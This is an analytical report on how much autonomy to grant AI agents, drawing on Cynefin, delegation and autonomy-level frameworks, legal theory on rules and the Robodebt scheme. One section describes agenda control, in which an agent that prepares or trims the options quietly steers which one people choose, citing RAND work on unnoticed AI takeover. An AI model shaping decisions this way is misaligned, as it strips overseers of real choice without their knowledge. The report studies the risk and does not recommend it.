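# Matching AI autonomy to rule-bound, ambiguous and uncertain problems

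## The advice to match autonomy to the kind of problem

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, sending messages or making payments. The term has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Under both definitions, someone delegates work to the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation is more than splitting a job into parts, because authority, responsibility and accountability move with the task. The principal is the person or organisation that hands over a decision and bears the result. The principal has to set the agent's autonomy level, which is how much the agent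 may decide and do before a person must act, approve or look.

Managers, consultants and researchers often advise principals to match an agent's autonomy to the kind of problem, advice this report calls the matching rule. If stated rules and observable facts determine the right answer, the problem is rule-bound and the agent can have wide authority. The agent should have less authority when the problem is ambiguous, meaning that an instruction is unclear or the situation is open to conflicting readings. It should have the least under Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can give well-founded probabilities or even list all the possible outcomes (decision theorists keep the word "risk" for uncertainty with known probabilities).

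The idea is older than AI agents. Management teaching distinguishes programmed decisions, such as ordering production supplies, from nonprogrammed ones, such as a merger. In nonprogrammed decisions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Making*, nobody knows the appropriate solution or the outcome. Recent versions of the idea assign the programmed decisions to AI. Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* gives AI the "derived" judgments, which stay within limits other people have set, and leaves people the "original" ones: setting goals, ranking priorities and answering for what happens. Purdue University's *Complementing work with AI* proposes automating routine work and moving the people this frees to complex tasks. It also warns that people often delegate badly because they misjudge their own strengths and limits.

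### Three questions before delegating

Duke Corporate Education's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment*, a 2026 article for executives, turns the advice into a test. Its writers, who run a foresight practice, blame most failures of AI in companies on category errors, in which firms use AI for decisions it is poorly suited to and underuse it where it excels. They support this claim with examples but no figures.

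The categories, complicated and complex, are two of the domains in Cynefin, a framework that sorts problems by how cause relates to effect. A complicated problem has stable causes and effects that experts can work out before acting. The article's examples include aircraft engines, fraud detection and protein folding. In a complex problem, people can identify causes and effects only afterwards, and the pattern may not repeat. The article's examples include geopolitics and financial markets. To tell the two apart, a leader asks whether the parameters are known, whether there is a right answer that someone can verify, and whether anyone can assess causes before acting. If two or three of the answers are no, the problem is complex, and AI should support a person's judgment without replacing it.

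Two of the three questions concern how much anyone can know beforehand. The one about a verifiable answer concerns checkability, or how easily and reliably someone can verify a result before it does harm. A result can be easy to check even when little is known beforehand. For example, a mathematician may have no idea how to find a proof that a computer could check in a minute.

An imaginary insurer's AI agent faces three decisions. A driver claims for a cracked windscreen, and a fixed schedule lists what the insurer pays for each model of car. A householder claims for a floor ruined by a pipe that leaked behind a wall for nine days. The policy covers "sudden escape of water" but excludes "gradual seepage", and the householder and the insurer disagree about which applies. A manufacturer asks for cover against fires in a new type of home battery. Nobody has ever claimed for such a fire, so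 the insurer has no past losses to base a price on.

The windscreen gets three yeses and the battery gets three noes. The insurer does not know how often or how badly the batteries will burn, nobody can verify a premium on the day of the quote, and engineers may learn what starts the fires only after several have happened. The clause is harder to place. Both sides agree on the facts and the cause of the damage is plain, but the clause gets one no because there is no right answer to verify until a court or an ombudsman gives one. One no is below the article's threshold, so the clause stays among the problems suited to AI. But if the claims manager takes "causes" to include what will follow from paying or refusing, such as a complaint, a lawsuit or a precedent for every other slow leak, the dispute gets two noes and counts as complex.

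The article's treatment of financial markets shows something similar. It describes them as a complex environment in which neither people nor AI do well, but it also reports, without alarm, that AI executes millions of trades a day that once needed a trader's judgment. Presumably a single trade within preset limits is one kind of problem and the course of the market is another. If so, the right level of autonomy depends on how much activity one counts as a single decision. Duke Corporate Education partly concedes this by calling most real initiatives hybrids. Entering a new market, for example, involves tax structures and demand models, which the article suggests automating, and guesses about future regulation and consumer trust, for which it suggests keeping a person accountable.

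### The rule as an argument

Advocates of the matching rule rarely spell out its reasoning. It needs four premises.

1. AI agents decide well in rule-bound problems and worse as ambiguity and uncertainty grow.
2. People decide better where AI agents are weak.
3. The principal can tell the kind of problem in advance.
4. No other feature of the decision overturns the ranking.

If all four hold, autonomy should fall as a problem moves from rule-bound to ambiguous to uncertain.

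The first premise gets most of the attention, but it settles very little on its own, because the principal is choosing between the agent and a person. If *a* is the expected value of the agent's decision, *h* is the expected value of the person's, and *c* is the value of the time and wages the principal saves by leaving the person out, then the principal gains by delegating whenever *a* + *c* > *h*. Uncertainty may lower *a* a great deal, but it weakens the case for delegating only if it lowers *a* more than it lowers *h*.

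Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent settles 99% of windscreen claims correctly and a claims handler settles 97%. On disputed clauses, the agent's reading survives appeal 80% of the time and the handler's 88%. On new dangers like the battery, the agent's price is close enough to the true cost 30% of the time and the underwriter's 25%. The agent gets worse at every step, consistent with the first premise. On accuracy alone, the insurer should still take the disputed clause away from the agent and let it price the battery.

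Duke Corporate Education grants that people do not predict better than machines in complex environments, where machines do not predict well either. It argues instead for a human decision-maker because only people can redefine a problem, invent options without precedent, and own a choice whose outcome nobody can know. Owning a choice is a matter of responsibility, so that part of the argument would stand however accurate the agents became. But whether only people can redefine problems and invent options is a question of fact. The article's evidence for invention is Muhammad Ali's unprecedented tactics against George Foreman in 1974. It also reports that a team at MIT used generative AI in 2025 to design new molecules, some of them promising antibiotics. The article counts that as innovation in a complicated domain and reserves "invention" for complex ones, which comes close to making the claim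 that only people can invent true by definition.

Two careful people could apply the same test in advance and disagree about what kind of problem they have, as the leaking pipe example showed.

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on its delegation: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the task requires) and subjectivity. The matching rule can rank decisions by uncertainty only if the other ten rise and fall with it or matter less, and there is no general reason why they should. Deleting a database while following a clear rule is much harder to undo than guessing wrongly in a draft email. The possible harm can be high whether a problem is rule-bound or uncertain.

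Tomašev and colleagues also borrow from contingency theory, the management theory that no single structure suits every organisation. They suggest that in a stable setting people can check an agent's work at fixed points, while in a highly uncertain one they should step in when something unexpected comes up. On this view, uncertainty affects when and how people should supervise an agent, which a principal cannot specify by raising or lowering the agent's autonomy.

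### Five levels of autonomy

We need a scale of autonomy to say that it should fall. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request, in which a user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The last column of the table applies these levels to the insurer's disputed clause.

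| Level and user's role | The research request in Feng and colleagues' example | The disputed clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent offers search terms, summaries and bits of code | A claims handler reads the policy and asks the agent to look up earlier cases |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they share out the tasks; the user can take over at any time | The agent assembles the facts while the handler works on the wording |
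| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and executes, asking for the user's preferences and knowledge; the user can comment or pause it but not take over | The agent writes the decision and asks the handler how the firm usually reads "sudden" |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it needs a password, say, or consent to a consequential step | The agent reaches a decision; the handler approves the letter |
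| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or switch it off | The agent decides and sends the letter |

Other researchers already use the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty agents on the market, includes only systems at level 2 or higher.

Feng and colleagues seldom use the kind of problem to decide where each level of autonomy fits. They recommend the operator level for high-stakes work that takes expertise, the collaborator level partly for tasks that people learn from doing themselves, and the approver level for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. Contrary to the matching rule, they also suggest that full autonomy may be justified where information is too complex for users to follow, because involving them would introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone. They give no measured example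 of this. Information can also be too complex to follow without being unpredictable, so the suggestion does not address uncertain problems.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a modest one run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the word differently. They define autonomy as the *capacity* to act without external direction, which is closer to capability, and list it with efficacy, goal complexity and generality as one of four dimensions of an agent. It helps to use "capability" for what an agent is able to do and "authority" for what its principal permits.

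*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026), a framework from a team at ExxonMobil, builds a procedure on this difference. Reviewers score every system on two scales. The capability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run a whole operation. The authority scale starts at A1, where a person carries out the task and calls the agent for parts of it. At A2 the agent only advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 it pursues goals within fixed constraints without anyone approving each step. At A5 people set policy and the agent does the rest. Reviewers assess capability first, and the result caps the authority they may grant. Then they ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

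The team describes two working systems, each with less authority than its capability would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole repair, which puts it at C4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data systems. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 unstructured reports a year from oil and gas fields. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, so it recommends and people act. Zheng and colleagues give three reasons for the lower level: nobody can check the system's output against an independent source of truth, engineers cannot retrieve wrongly sized equipment from the well, and reading the reports correctly often takes an engineer's tacit knowledge.

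Only the last of those reasons has much to do with how ambiguous the problem is. The others concern checkability and reversibility, and the worry about the repair jobs is about stakes. The company chose these two cases to illustrate its own procedure, and there is no data on whether the lower setting led to better results. Still, the cases show which considerations practitioners use when they must justify a level. They also expose a gap in the matching rule's argument, because its first premise is about capability but its conclusion is about authority. The fourth premise has to cover everything the ExxonMobil team considers between the two scores.

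The cap seems too strict for some rule-bound problems. A plain program that looks up a car model in a schedule and pays the listed sum has very little capability, C1 at most. Zheng and colleagues' table allows a C1 system no more than A1 authority, so a person would have to run the program for each windscreen. Few insurers would want that. Elsewhere, Zheng and colleagues allow that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. This view, which Feng and colleagues share, seems better, because the program's narrow task makes it safe to leave alone.

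People who use agents daily may decide how much authority to give them based on familiarity with the tool. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and they give it more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic also found that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. Familiarity is a sensible basis for granting autonomy, but a scale from rule-bound to uncertain problems doesn't include it.

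### Framing a decision and choosing

An autonomy level specifies who acts and who approves, but not who drew up the options. Duke Corporate Education divides every decision into structuring, which means defining the problem and the available options, and choosing among those options. It takes this distinction from *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND.

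Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. They analyze decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, sets of members who settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. AI can reduce human agency in three ways: people may drop out of the deciding group, AI systems may join it, or AI systems may shape which alternatives reach the people who decide, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. The formal terminal state of this process is one in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

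The insurer's battery shows how the routes differ. If three underwriters decide by majority whether to decline the cover, offer it with a cap on payouts, or offer it in full, any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition. There are three such pairs, all human. If the agent replaces one underwriter, it belongs to two of the three pairs, a change anyone can see by counting them. Alternatively, people could hold all three seats while the agent only prepares the meeting. In this example, the first underwriter prefers declining, then a cap, then full cover. The second prefers a cap, then full cover, then declining. The third prefers full cover, then declining, then a cap. They vote between two options, then between the winner and the third option.

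- If declining meets the cap first, declining wins, and then loses to full cover.
- If the cap meets full cover first, the cap wins, and then loses to declining.
- If declining meets full cover first, full cover wins, and then loses to the cap.

The insurer adopts whichever option the agent leaves until last, even though the agent has no vote and every underwriter has voted honestly.

Political scientists knew about this kind of power long before AI. Under the theory reviewed in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an agenda setter has almost dictatorial influence if everyone votes sincerely and considerably less if people vote strategically. The paper shows that this influence grows again, even over strategic voters, when the setter can use every type of agenda that ordinary parliamentary practice allows. Those results concern options that everyone can see, but an agent that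 drafts a shortlist can also leave options off it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the effect practically invisible, since people never learn of the options the AI has excluded. On the disputed clause, an agent might offer the handler a choice of paying, refusing or splitting the difference, and omit the option of sending a plumber to find out how the pipe failed.

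This causes trouble for the matching rule in complex problems, where the rule is most cautious. Duke Corporate Education wants AI to support human judgment there, and a natural way to arrange that is for the agent to prepare the options and a person to pick one. But the article's reason for keeping people involved is that they redefine problems and invent options. An insurer that leaves the shortlist to the agent and the final choice to the underwriter has given the agent the part of the decision that, on this argument, it needed the underwriter for. Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he expects to accept whatever it gives him. An underwriter assessing the battery could likewise write down the possible terms before opening the agent's list.

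## The Cynefin framework and its use for AI

The Cynefin framework has five domains, including the complicated and the complex. Dave Snowden began work on it at IBM in 1999 to manage the knowledge of the company's staff. The name, pronounced roughly kuh-NEV-in, is a Welsh word for habitat, and Snowden uses it as a reminder that people's many roots shape them in ways they never fully notice. *The new dynamics of strategy* (Kurtz and Snowden, 2003) described the framework in detail. *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) adapted it for executives in the *Harvard Business Review* and made it popular.

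Kurtz and Snowden began with the criticism that managers and consultants tend to assume that human affairs follow discoverable causal laws, that people choose rationally, and that a rival who acquires a capability means to use it. They argue that each assumption holds in some settings but not all.

### The five domains

Each domain has its own sequence of action. The examples below are Snowden and Boone's. The domains appear under their current names, with older names in parentheses.

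| Domain | Cause and effect | Sequence of action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (known, simple) | Stable and obvious to everyone | Sense, categorise, respond: establish the facts, find the category, follow established practice | A borrower pays less than the sum due, and an employee does what the loan documents prescribe |
| Complicated (knowable) | Stable, but only analysis or expertise reveals them | Sense, analyse, respond | A car engine knocks, and a mechanic diagnoses the fault |
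| Complex | Visible only in retrospect, and the pattern may not repeat | Probe, sense, respond: run experiments that are safe to fail, then build on what works | YouTube's founders could not foresee how people would use online video, so they supported the uses that appeared |
| Chaotic | No relationship anyone can perceive, and no time to look for one | Act, sense, respond: restore some order first | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
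| Confusion (disorder) | Nobody knows which of the other four domains applies | Break the situation into parts and assign each part to a domain | Factions in a leadership team argue over what sort of problem they have |

The clear and complicated domains are both ordered, and they differ largely in how much time and money it takes to find the answer. According to Kurtz and Snowden, anything knowable can become known if someone spends enough time and money on it, but trusting an expert usually takes less of both. By "known" they mean known to the organisation or to society. An insurance clerk who has never seen the windscreen schedule still faces a clear problem, because the clerk can look it up.

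Snowden and Boone observe that managers can easily delegate decisions and automate work in the clear domain, so part of the matching rule was published well before language models could act as agents. They also place the clear domain next to the chaotic one, because when things run smoothly for a long time, people grow complacent, miss a change in conditions and react too late. Kurtz and Snowden consider this border the most dangerous in the framework.

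### Patterns that make sense only afterwards

Kurtz and Snowden call the main feature of complex problems retrospective coherence, meaning that people can see a pattern once it has formed but could not have predicted it. Many parties interact, and any of several patterns could form. Whichever one does will look logical afterwards, as any of the others would have.

Suppose the insurer starts paying slow-leak claims within a day. In one town complaints fall, and the claims manager concludes that speed builds trust. In another town a plumber teaches customers how to word a claim, claims triple, and the manager concludes that easy money encourages abuse. Both explanations fit the facts, but the manager could not have used either one to predict what would happen in each town.

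A procedure written after the first town would record a real pattern but still fail in the second. Kurtz and Snowden accept that patterns in a complex problem may repeat for a time. But nobody can inspect what produces them, so nobody knows when they will stop, and studying the system may disturb it. Staff who follow a procedure based on an old pattern are then unprepared for new ones.

An AI model trained on past claims has much the same weakness as the written procedure, which is probably the best reason Cynefin gives for caution about AI in complex problems. But Kurtz and Snowden make the same objection to human experts, whose opinions also rest on patterns that used to be stable, so this is not a reason to prefer people. They describe West Point graduates who had to run playtime at a kindergarten. The graduates set objectives, prepared backup plans and tried to impose order, but the result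 was chaos. The teachers let the children play freely at first, then encouraged the patterns they liked and disrupted the rest. The teachers' method was better, but the story doesn't show that only people could use it. An AI agent that tries small changes in price and drops the ones that go badly is also probing, provided the experiments are safe to fail.

Snowden and Boone's advice on control seems to run against the matching rule, which grants more freedom on clear problems than on complex ones. They recommend command and control for clear problems. For complex ones, they tell leaders to set some barriers, step back and tolerate failure, because too much control stops useful patterns from appearing. For example, 3M let its researchers spend 15% of their time on any project that interested them, which led to the Post-it Note.

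The two pieces of advice are compatible if we distinguish authority to act from discretion over what to do. The insurer's windscreen agent can pay thousands of claims without anyone's approval, but it has no discretion because the schedule fixes every sum. 3M's researchers, by contrast, did have discretion. Perhaps AI agents would use discretion badly in complex problems, but that claim needs evidence about AI agents.

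### Sense-making and sorting

Kurtz and Snowden call Cynefin a sense-making framework rather than a categorisation framework. They say its value lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in its effect on how its users think and decide. In a typical session, a group first collects concrete items about the issue, such as events, products or anecdotes. The group then discusses the four extreme corners of the diagram, including one where everyone knows the right answer and one where no right answer exists. People place the items wherever they seem to belong, arguing as they go, and draw the boundaries only afterwards. The group builds the framework anew each time, with distinctions that suit its own situation.

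In one session, participants had written fictional histories of their organisation, each with at least one required accident. When they had placed everything, the only items in the chaotic domain were these required accidents. One participant remarked that the group was being complacent. Kurtz and Snowden consider this kind of self-awareness the exercise's highest achievement.

They also warn against expecting to find order or "un-order", their word for order that nobody designed, on its own. Most historic towns mix planned and unplanned streets, and most organisations run on both a formal hierarchy and informal trust, so separating the two is useful but artificial. Snowden and Boone give an example from Palatine, Illinois, where a gunman murdered seven people in a restaurant in 1993. Deputy police chief Walter Gasior had to stem the first panic (chaotic), keep the department's routine work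 going (clear), bring in experts (complicated) and calm the town over the following weeks (complex). Police using an AI agent in such a response might choose an autonomy level for each part, since no single level would suit the whole.

The 2007 article is nevertheless mostly about classification. It tells leaders to identify which context they are in and lists how to act in each. After the article won an award, Snowden explained on the blog of Cognitive Edge (now the Cynefin Company) that this emphasis suited the audience. He described Cynefin as a hybrid, built from people's interpretations of their situation but with dimensions based on natural science, and conceded that it can serve as a taxonomy "with care". He added that rigid categories work well when little changes but are dangerous when change is rapid and novelty likely. IBM took three years to update its classification of knowledge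 to reflect the use of storytelling, and by then the practice had moved on.

A checklist that sorts decisions for AI uses Cynefin as a taxonomy in a field that changes every few months. By Snowden's standard, this use requires a good deal of care.

### Critics and the missing tests

*A Critical Systems Thinking overview* (Jackson, 2021) reviews a guide to managing crises that Snowden co-wrote for the European Union's science hub. Michael Jackson, a systems theorist, objects mainly to "naturalising", Snowden's term for basing an account of how people make sense of the world on natural science. The guide says that stories bring people into coordinated action by acting as strange attractors, a term from the mathematics of dynamic systems. Jackson replies that people act together because they share values and intentions, and that the term is at most a nice metaphor. He also complains that the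 guide omits power, conflicts of interest and discrimination, and ignores established systems methods for organising delegated work and reconciling different views.

Snowden answered in March 2021 on the Cynefin Company's blog that natural science constrains theories of human behaviour but does not supply the whole theory, and that Cynefin also draws on philosophy and anthropology. The natural sciences have the advantage that researchers test their explanations and other scientists check the experiments. Snowden also criticised systems thinkers for relying on workshops and assuming that agreement reached there will lead to action.

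In April, Jackson withdrew his remark that Snowden needed social theory, calling it "too loose". He maintained that Snowden favours social science modelled on the natural sciences, even though social situations tend to be unique and change as soon as anyone experiments on them. Snowden's second reply, Cognitive Edge's *science as a counter factual*, denies that social science must follow that model and suggests using natural science to establish what is impossible. For example, people often fail to see a gorilla in plain sight when they are not expecting one, and an organisation does better to work with that limit than to try to train people out of it.

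Jackson's complaint about power matters most for delegation. Under the matching rule, whoever names the domain also decides how much say a person will have. An insurer that labels disputed leaks "clear" can automate its refusals, and the householder has no part in choosing the label. Emiliani, in *Thoughts On the Cynefin Framework*, likewise finds that Cynefin neglects the institutional power of leaders. He proposes an extra domain, "Closed", and separate frameworks for leaders and workers.

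A more radical objection is that every problem involving people is complex. Writing about programme evaluation, Mowles (2014) argues in *Complex, but not quite complex enough* that people's intentions always interweave to produce outcomes nobody intended. If so, even the windscreen schedule belongs to the complex domain, since repairers who learn the listed sums may start charging exactly those sums. Kurtz and Snowden had already called the belief that everything is complex a trap. Their answer seems right for daily work, because an insurer can treat the schedule as fixed on most days and occasionally check whether repairers have adapted to it. But calling a problem "clear" is then a temporary judgement about what one can safely ignore.

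Whether or not the theory is sound, researchers could test Kurtz and Snowden's claim about Cynefin's effect on its users by giving some teams the framework, others a plain checklist and others nothing, then comparing how their decisions turn out. Product on Purpose, a practitioner library, reports finding no controlled or comparative study showing that classifying a problem with Cynefin improves decisions, but one practitioner's search is weak evidence that no such study exists.

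Researchers have used the Cynefin domains to interpret what people did. *Amidst Uncertainty -- or Not?* (2021) sorts decisions in early software startups and challenges the view that startups operate between the complex and chaotic domains. *Make it complicated* (2019) applies Cynefin and a leadership theory to changes in a hospital's obstetrics and gynaecology department, using interviews, observation and 86 documents. In both studies, the researchers applied the categories themselves during analysis, so the findings cannot show whether using Cynefin beforehand would have led to better choices.

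*Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts* matched nurses' ways of recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the Cynefin domains and found that their reasoning often stayed in one domain only temporarily. If a hospital set an AI agent's authority only once, based on the domain in which a case began, that level of authority could soon be wrong for the case.

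### Opposite advice for complicated problems

*Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable*, a March 2026 newsletter from the Cynefin Company, applies the framework to AI domain by domain. Machines dominate the clear domain, while people design the rules, watch for drift and step in when conditions change. In complicated problems, machines help with analysis and people make the decisions. People also lead in complex problems, where machines may help detect patterns after an experiment. People take charge in chaotic situations, which require authority, accountability and moral judgement (although automatic brakes already act in emergencies before a driver can). People must also work out which domain they are in. Here the company distinguishes confusion, which people want to escape, from aporia, uncertainty they deliberately maintain in order to learn.

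Duke Corporate Education assigns the complicated domain to AI. Its leading example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. It expects that automation will next spread to work with well-defined outcomes, repeating patterns and answers that someone can check easily and reliably, such as legal document review and claims processing.

The two organisations agree about the windscreen and the battery, but a claims manager needs the least help with those cases. They disagree about complicated problems, which they define in nearly the same way and which make up much of the work of engineers, accountants, doctors and lawyers. In the ruined floor case, finding out how the pipe failed is a complicated problem, because an engineer could determine the cause by examining it. Duke Corporate Education's advice would put an agent at about level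 4 or 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where it reaches the finding alone, while the Cynefin Company's would put it at level 1 or 2.

The split comes from different beliefs about what AI can do. The Cynefin Company offers Cynefin as a way to divide work by understanding the situation first, "not by debating capability". Yet its reasons are mostly claims about capability. It says that machines do not tire of repetitive tasks, do not understand context, trade-offs or consequences, and cannot create meaning, but it offers no measurements to support these claims. AlphaFold is a counterexample to the idea that experts must lead all complicated analysis, though a limited one, because predicting a protein's shape involves no trade-off between the interests of a householder and an insurer.

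A problem is complicated if analysis can find a good answer before anyone acts. That definition doesn't settle who should do the analysis or whether the analyst should also decide. Kurtz and Snowden separate these roles and note that a decision-maker who relies on an expert has to trust that expert. The Cynefin Company's *Of experts and expertise* adds that relying on experts saves effort in this domain, but that an expert's focus can become a kind of blindness. An AI agent could be the adviser, the decision-maker, both or neither. To choose, the insurer needs to know how often agents and engineers misdiagnose pipes, and what each mistake costs. The label "complicated" adds little once the insurer has those figures, and until then it can be used to support either organisation's advice.

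### When the agent is the complex part

In *Why GenAI-based coding agents are a complex domain in Cynefin* (2026), the software architect Chris Richardson argues that the domain depends on the tool as well as the problem. Programming languages, databases and other ordinary developer tools are clear or complicated because they follow stable rules that people can learn. But the output of a coding agent built on a language model depends on the wording of the request, the model's settings, the tools the agent calls, the documents it retrieves and the code around it, and a small change in any of these can change the output a great deal. A prompt that works with one version of a model may fail with the next. Users learn what works by trying it, so using the agent is itself a complex activity.

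An organisation that mistakes agents for ordinary automation will trust them too much and invest too little in feedback, guardrails and human checkpoints. Richardson does not conclude that developers should tightly restrict agents, but would make automated tests and live monitoring the main means of control, in place of written policy. Richardson would also have the teams that support developers spread what others have learned instead of enforcing one correct method.

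This is a problem for the matching rule, which gives agents the widest authority over rule-bound problems. A simple lookup program keeps the windscreen claim in the clear domain. If a language-model agent reads the driver's email, picks the model and sends the payment, the process may no longer be clear, even though the schedule still is. The agent might mistake a joke in the email for an instruction, and the error would seem easy to explain afterwards.

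Richardson partly attributes the unpredictability to language models generating text by sampling from probabilities. That part of the argument is weak, since a random process can still be well understood, like rolling a die. If the insurer tests a fixed version of the agent on 10,000 past windscreen claims and it gets 99% right, the insurer knows the error rate to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. As long as new claims resemble the old ones, the problem is closer to complicated than complex. Richardson's argument about interaction and change is stronger, because the insurer can't rely on that error rate after the supplier updates the model or somebody connects a new tool, or for claims unlike those in the test.

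How much an agent changes the class of a task therefore depends on how much the principal lets vary. Kurtz and Snowden observe that people, unlike ants, can move a system from complexity into order and keep it there. The insurer could have a coding agent write the lookup program, have staff test it against the schedule, and then run it without an agent.

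## Rule-bound problems and how automating them has failed

Under the matching rule, an agent gets its widest authority on rule-bound problems, which are roughly Cynefin's clear domain. A rule-bound problem must meet three conditions. The rules must give an answer for every case that comes up (coverage). Somebody must be able to observe the facts the rules depend on (observability). Following the rules must give the result their maker wanted (fit).

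The cracked windscreen seemed to meet all three, but any one can fail while the others hold. Coverage fails if the driver built the car from a kit, because the schedule doesn't list it. Observability fails if the insurer pays only for cracks that appeared after the policy began, since a photograph of a crack doesn't show its age. Fit fails if the schedule lists the price of new glass for every car but the driver has a small chip that a garage could fill for a tenth of that price. An agent that follows the schedule would then pay for new glass and waste most of the money.

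The kit car failure is the easiest to catch, because a program that looks up the car finds nothing. In the other two cases, the agent can produce a precise sum with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules written in ordinary language never cover every case clearly. In his 1958 example, a rule bans vehicles from a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a toy car may or may not count as one. General words have a core of plain cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature Hart called open texture. Definitions can reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot remove it either. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they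 would want in the cases they failed to foresee. For example, lawmakers who never considered electric toy cars have not weighed quiet in the park against children's pleasure in using them.

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied with a different case. Some veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Unlike Hart's toy car, the truck is a vehicle by any definition, so the ban clearly covers it. But the people who wrote the ban probably didn't mean to keep out memorials.

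If Hart is right, hardly any problem is completely rule-bound, and a principal has to ask how often doubtful cases come up. They come up rarely for a list of car models but may come up every week for the words "sudden escape of water".

But the insurer wrote those words and could write others. *Rules Versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, compares two ways to word a law. A rule fixes what the law requires before people act, for example by banning speeds above 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, leaves the content to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers in advance, and standards cost more to apply. In a simplified version of Kaplow's argument, a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to each case, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s*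 to apply. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if *n*(*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*, so rules suit cases that are frequent and alike.

Suppose the insurer replaces "gradual seepage" with "any leak that lasted more than fourteen days". If the new wording costs $60,000 to draft and saves $400 per dispute, it pays for itself after 150 disputes. The householder whose pipe leaked for nine days gets paid without an argument. The new wording has made an ambiguous problem rule-bound without changing the facts of the leak. However, the insurer now refuses a householder whose pipe leaked during a three-week hospital stay, which it may not have intended. And often nobody can tell when a leak behind a wall began.

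"Rule-bound" partly describes a problem (whether cases repeat, whether anyone can measure the facts) and partly describes how the principal has chosen to govern it. AI agents may shift that choice toward standards, because an agent that reads files cheaply makes a standard cheaper to apply. This complicates the matching rule, since a principal who wants to automate a decision can usually make it look rule-bound by writing a stricter rule. The errors remain but become harder to see, because the system is doing exactly what its instructions require. Two governments made mistakes of this kind on a large scale.

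### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services proposed it, and the government began it in 2015, looking for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). The Royal Commission published its report in July 2023, with 57 recommendations.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The scheme spread a year's earnings evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person appeared to owe money.

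Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 that the student earns in the same fortnight (the rates are invented). The student earns nothing while claiming, so A$500 is correct and the student owes nothing. Averaging spreads the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. At that income the student would be entitled to only A$75 a fortnight, and so appears to owe A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, or A$5,525 in total.

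Averaging works only if earnings are steady. An expert witness for the commission pointed out in The Conversation that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

Counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. An error rate would understate the problem, since a debt based on averaging alone had no lawful basis even if the person did owe something.

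The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The law set out how to treat each fortnight's earnings, but the department did not have the fortnightly figures, so the observability condition was not met. Payslips would have supplied the figures, but the department used an average instead, so the computer applied a different rule from the one parliament had passed. The substitute rule needed only facts the government already held, and it gave results the law did not allow.

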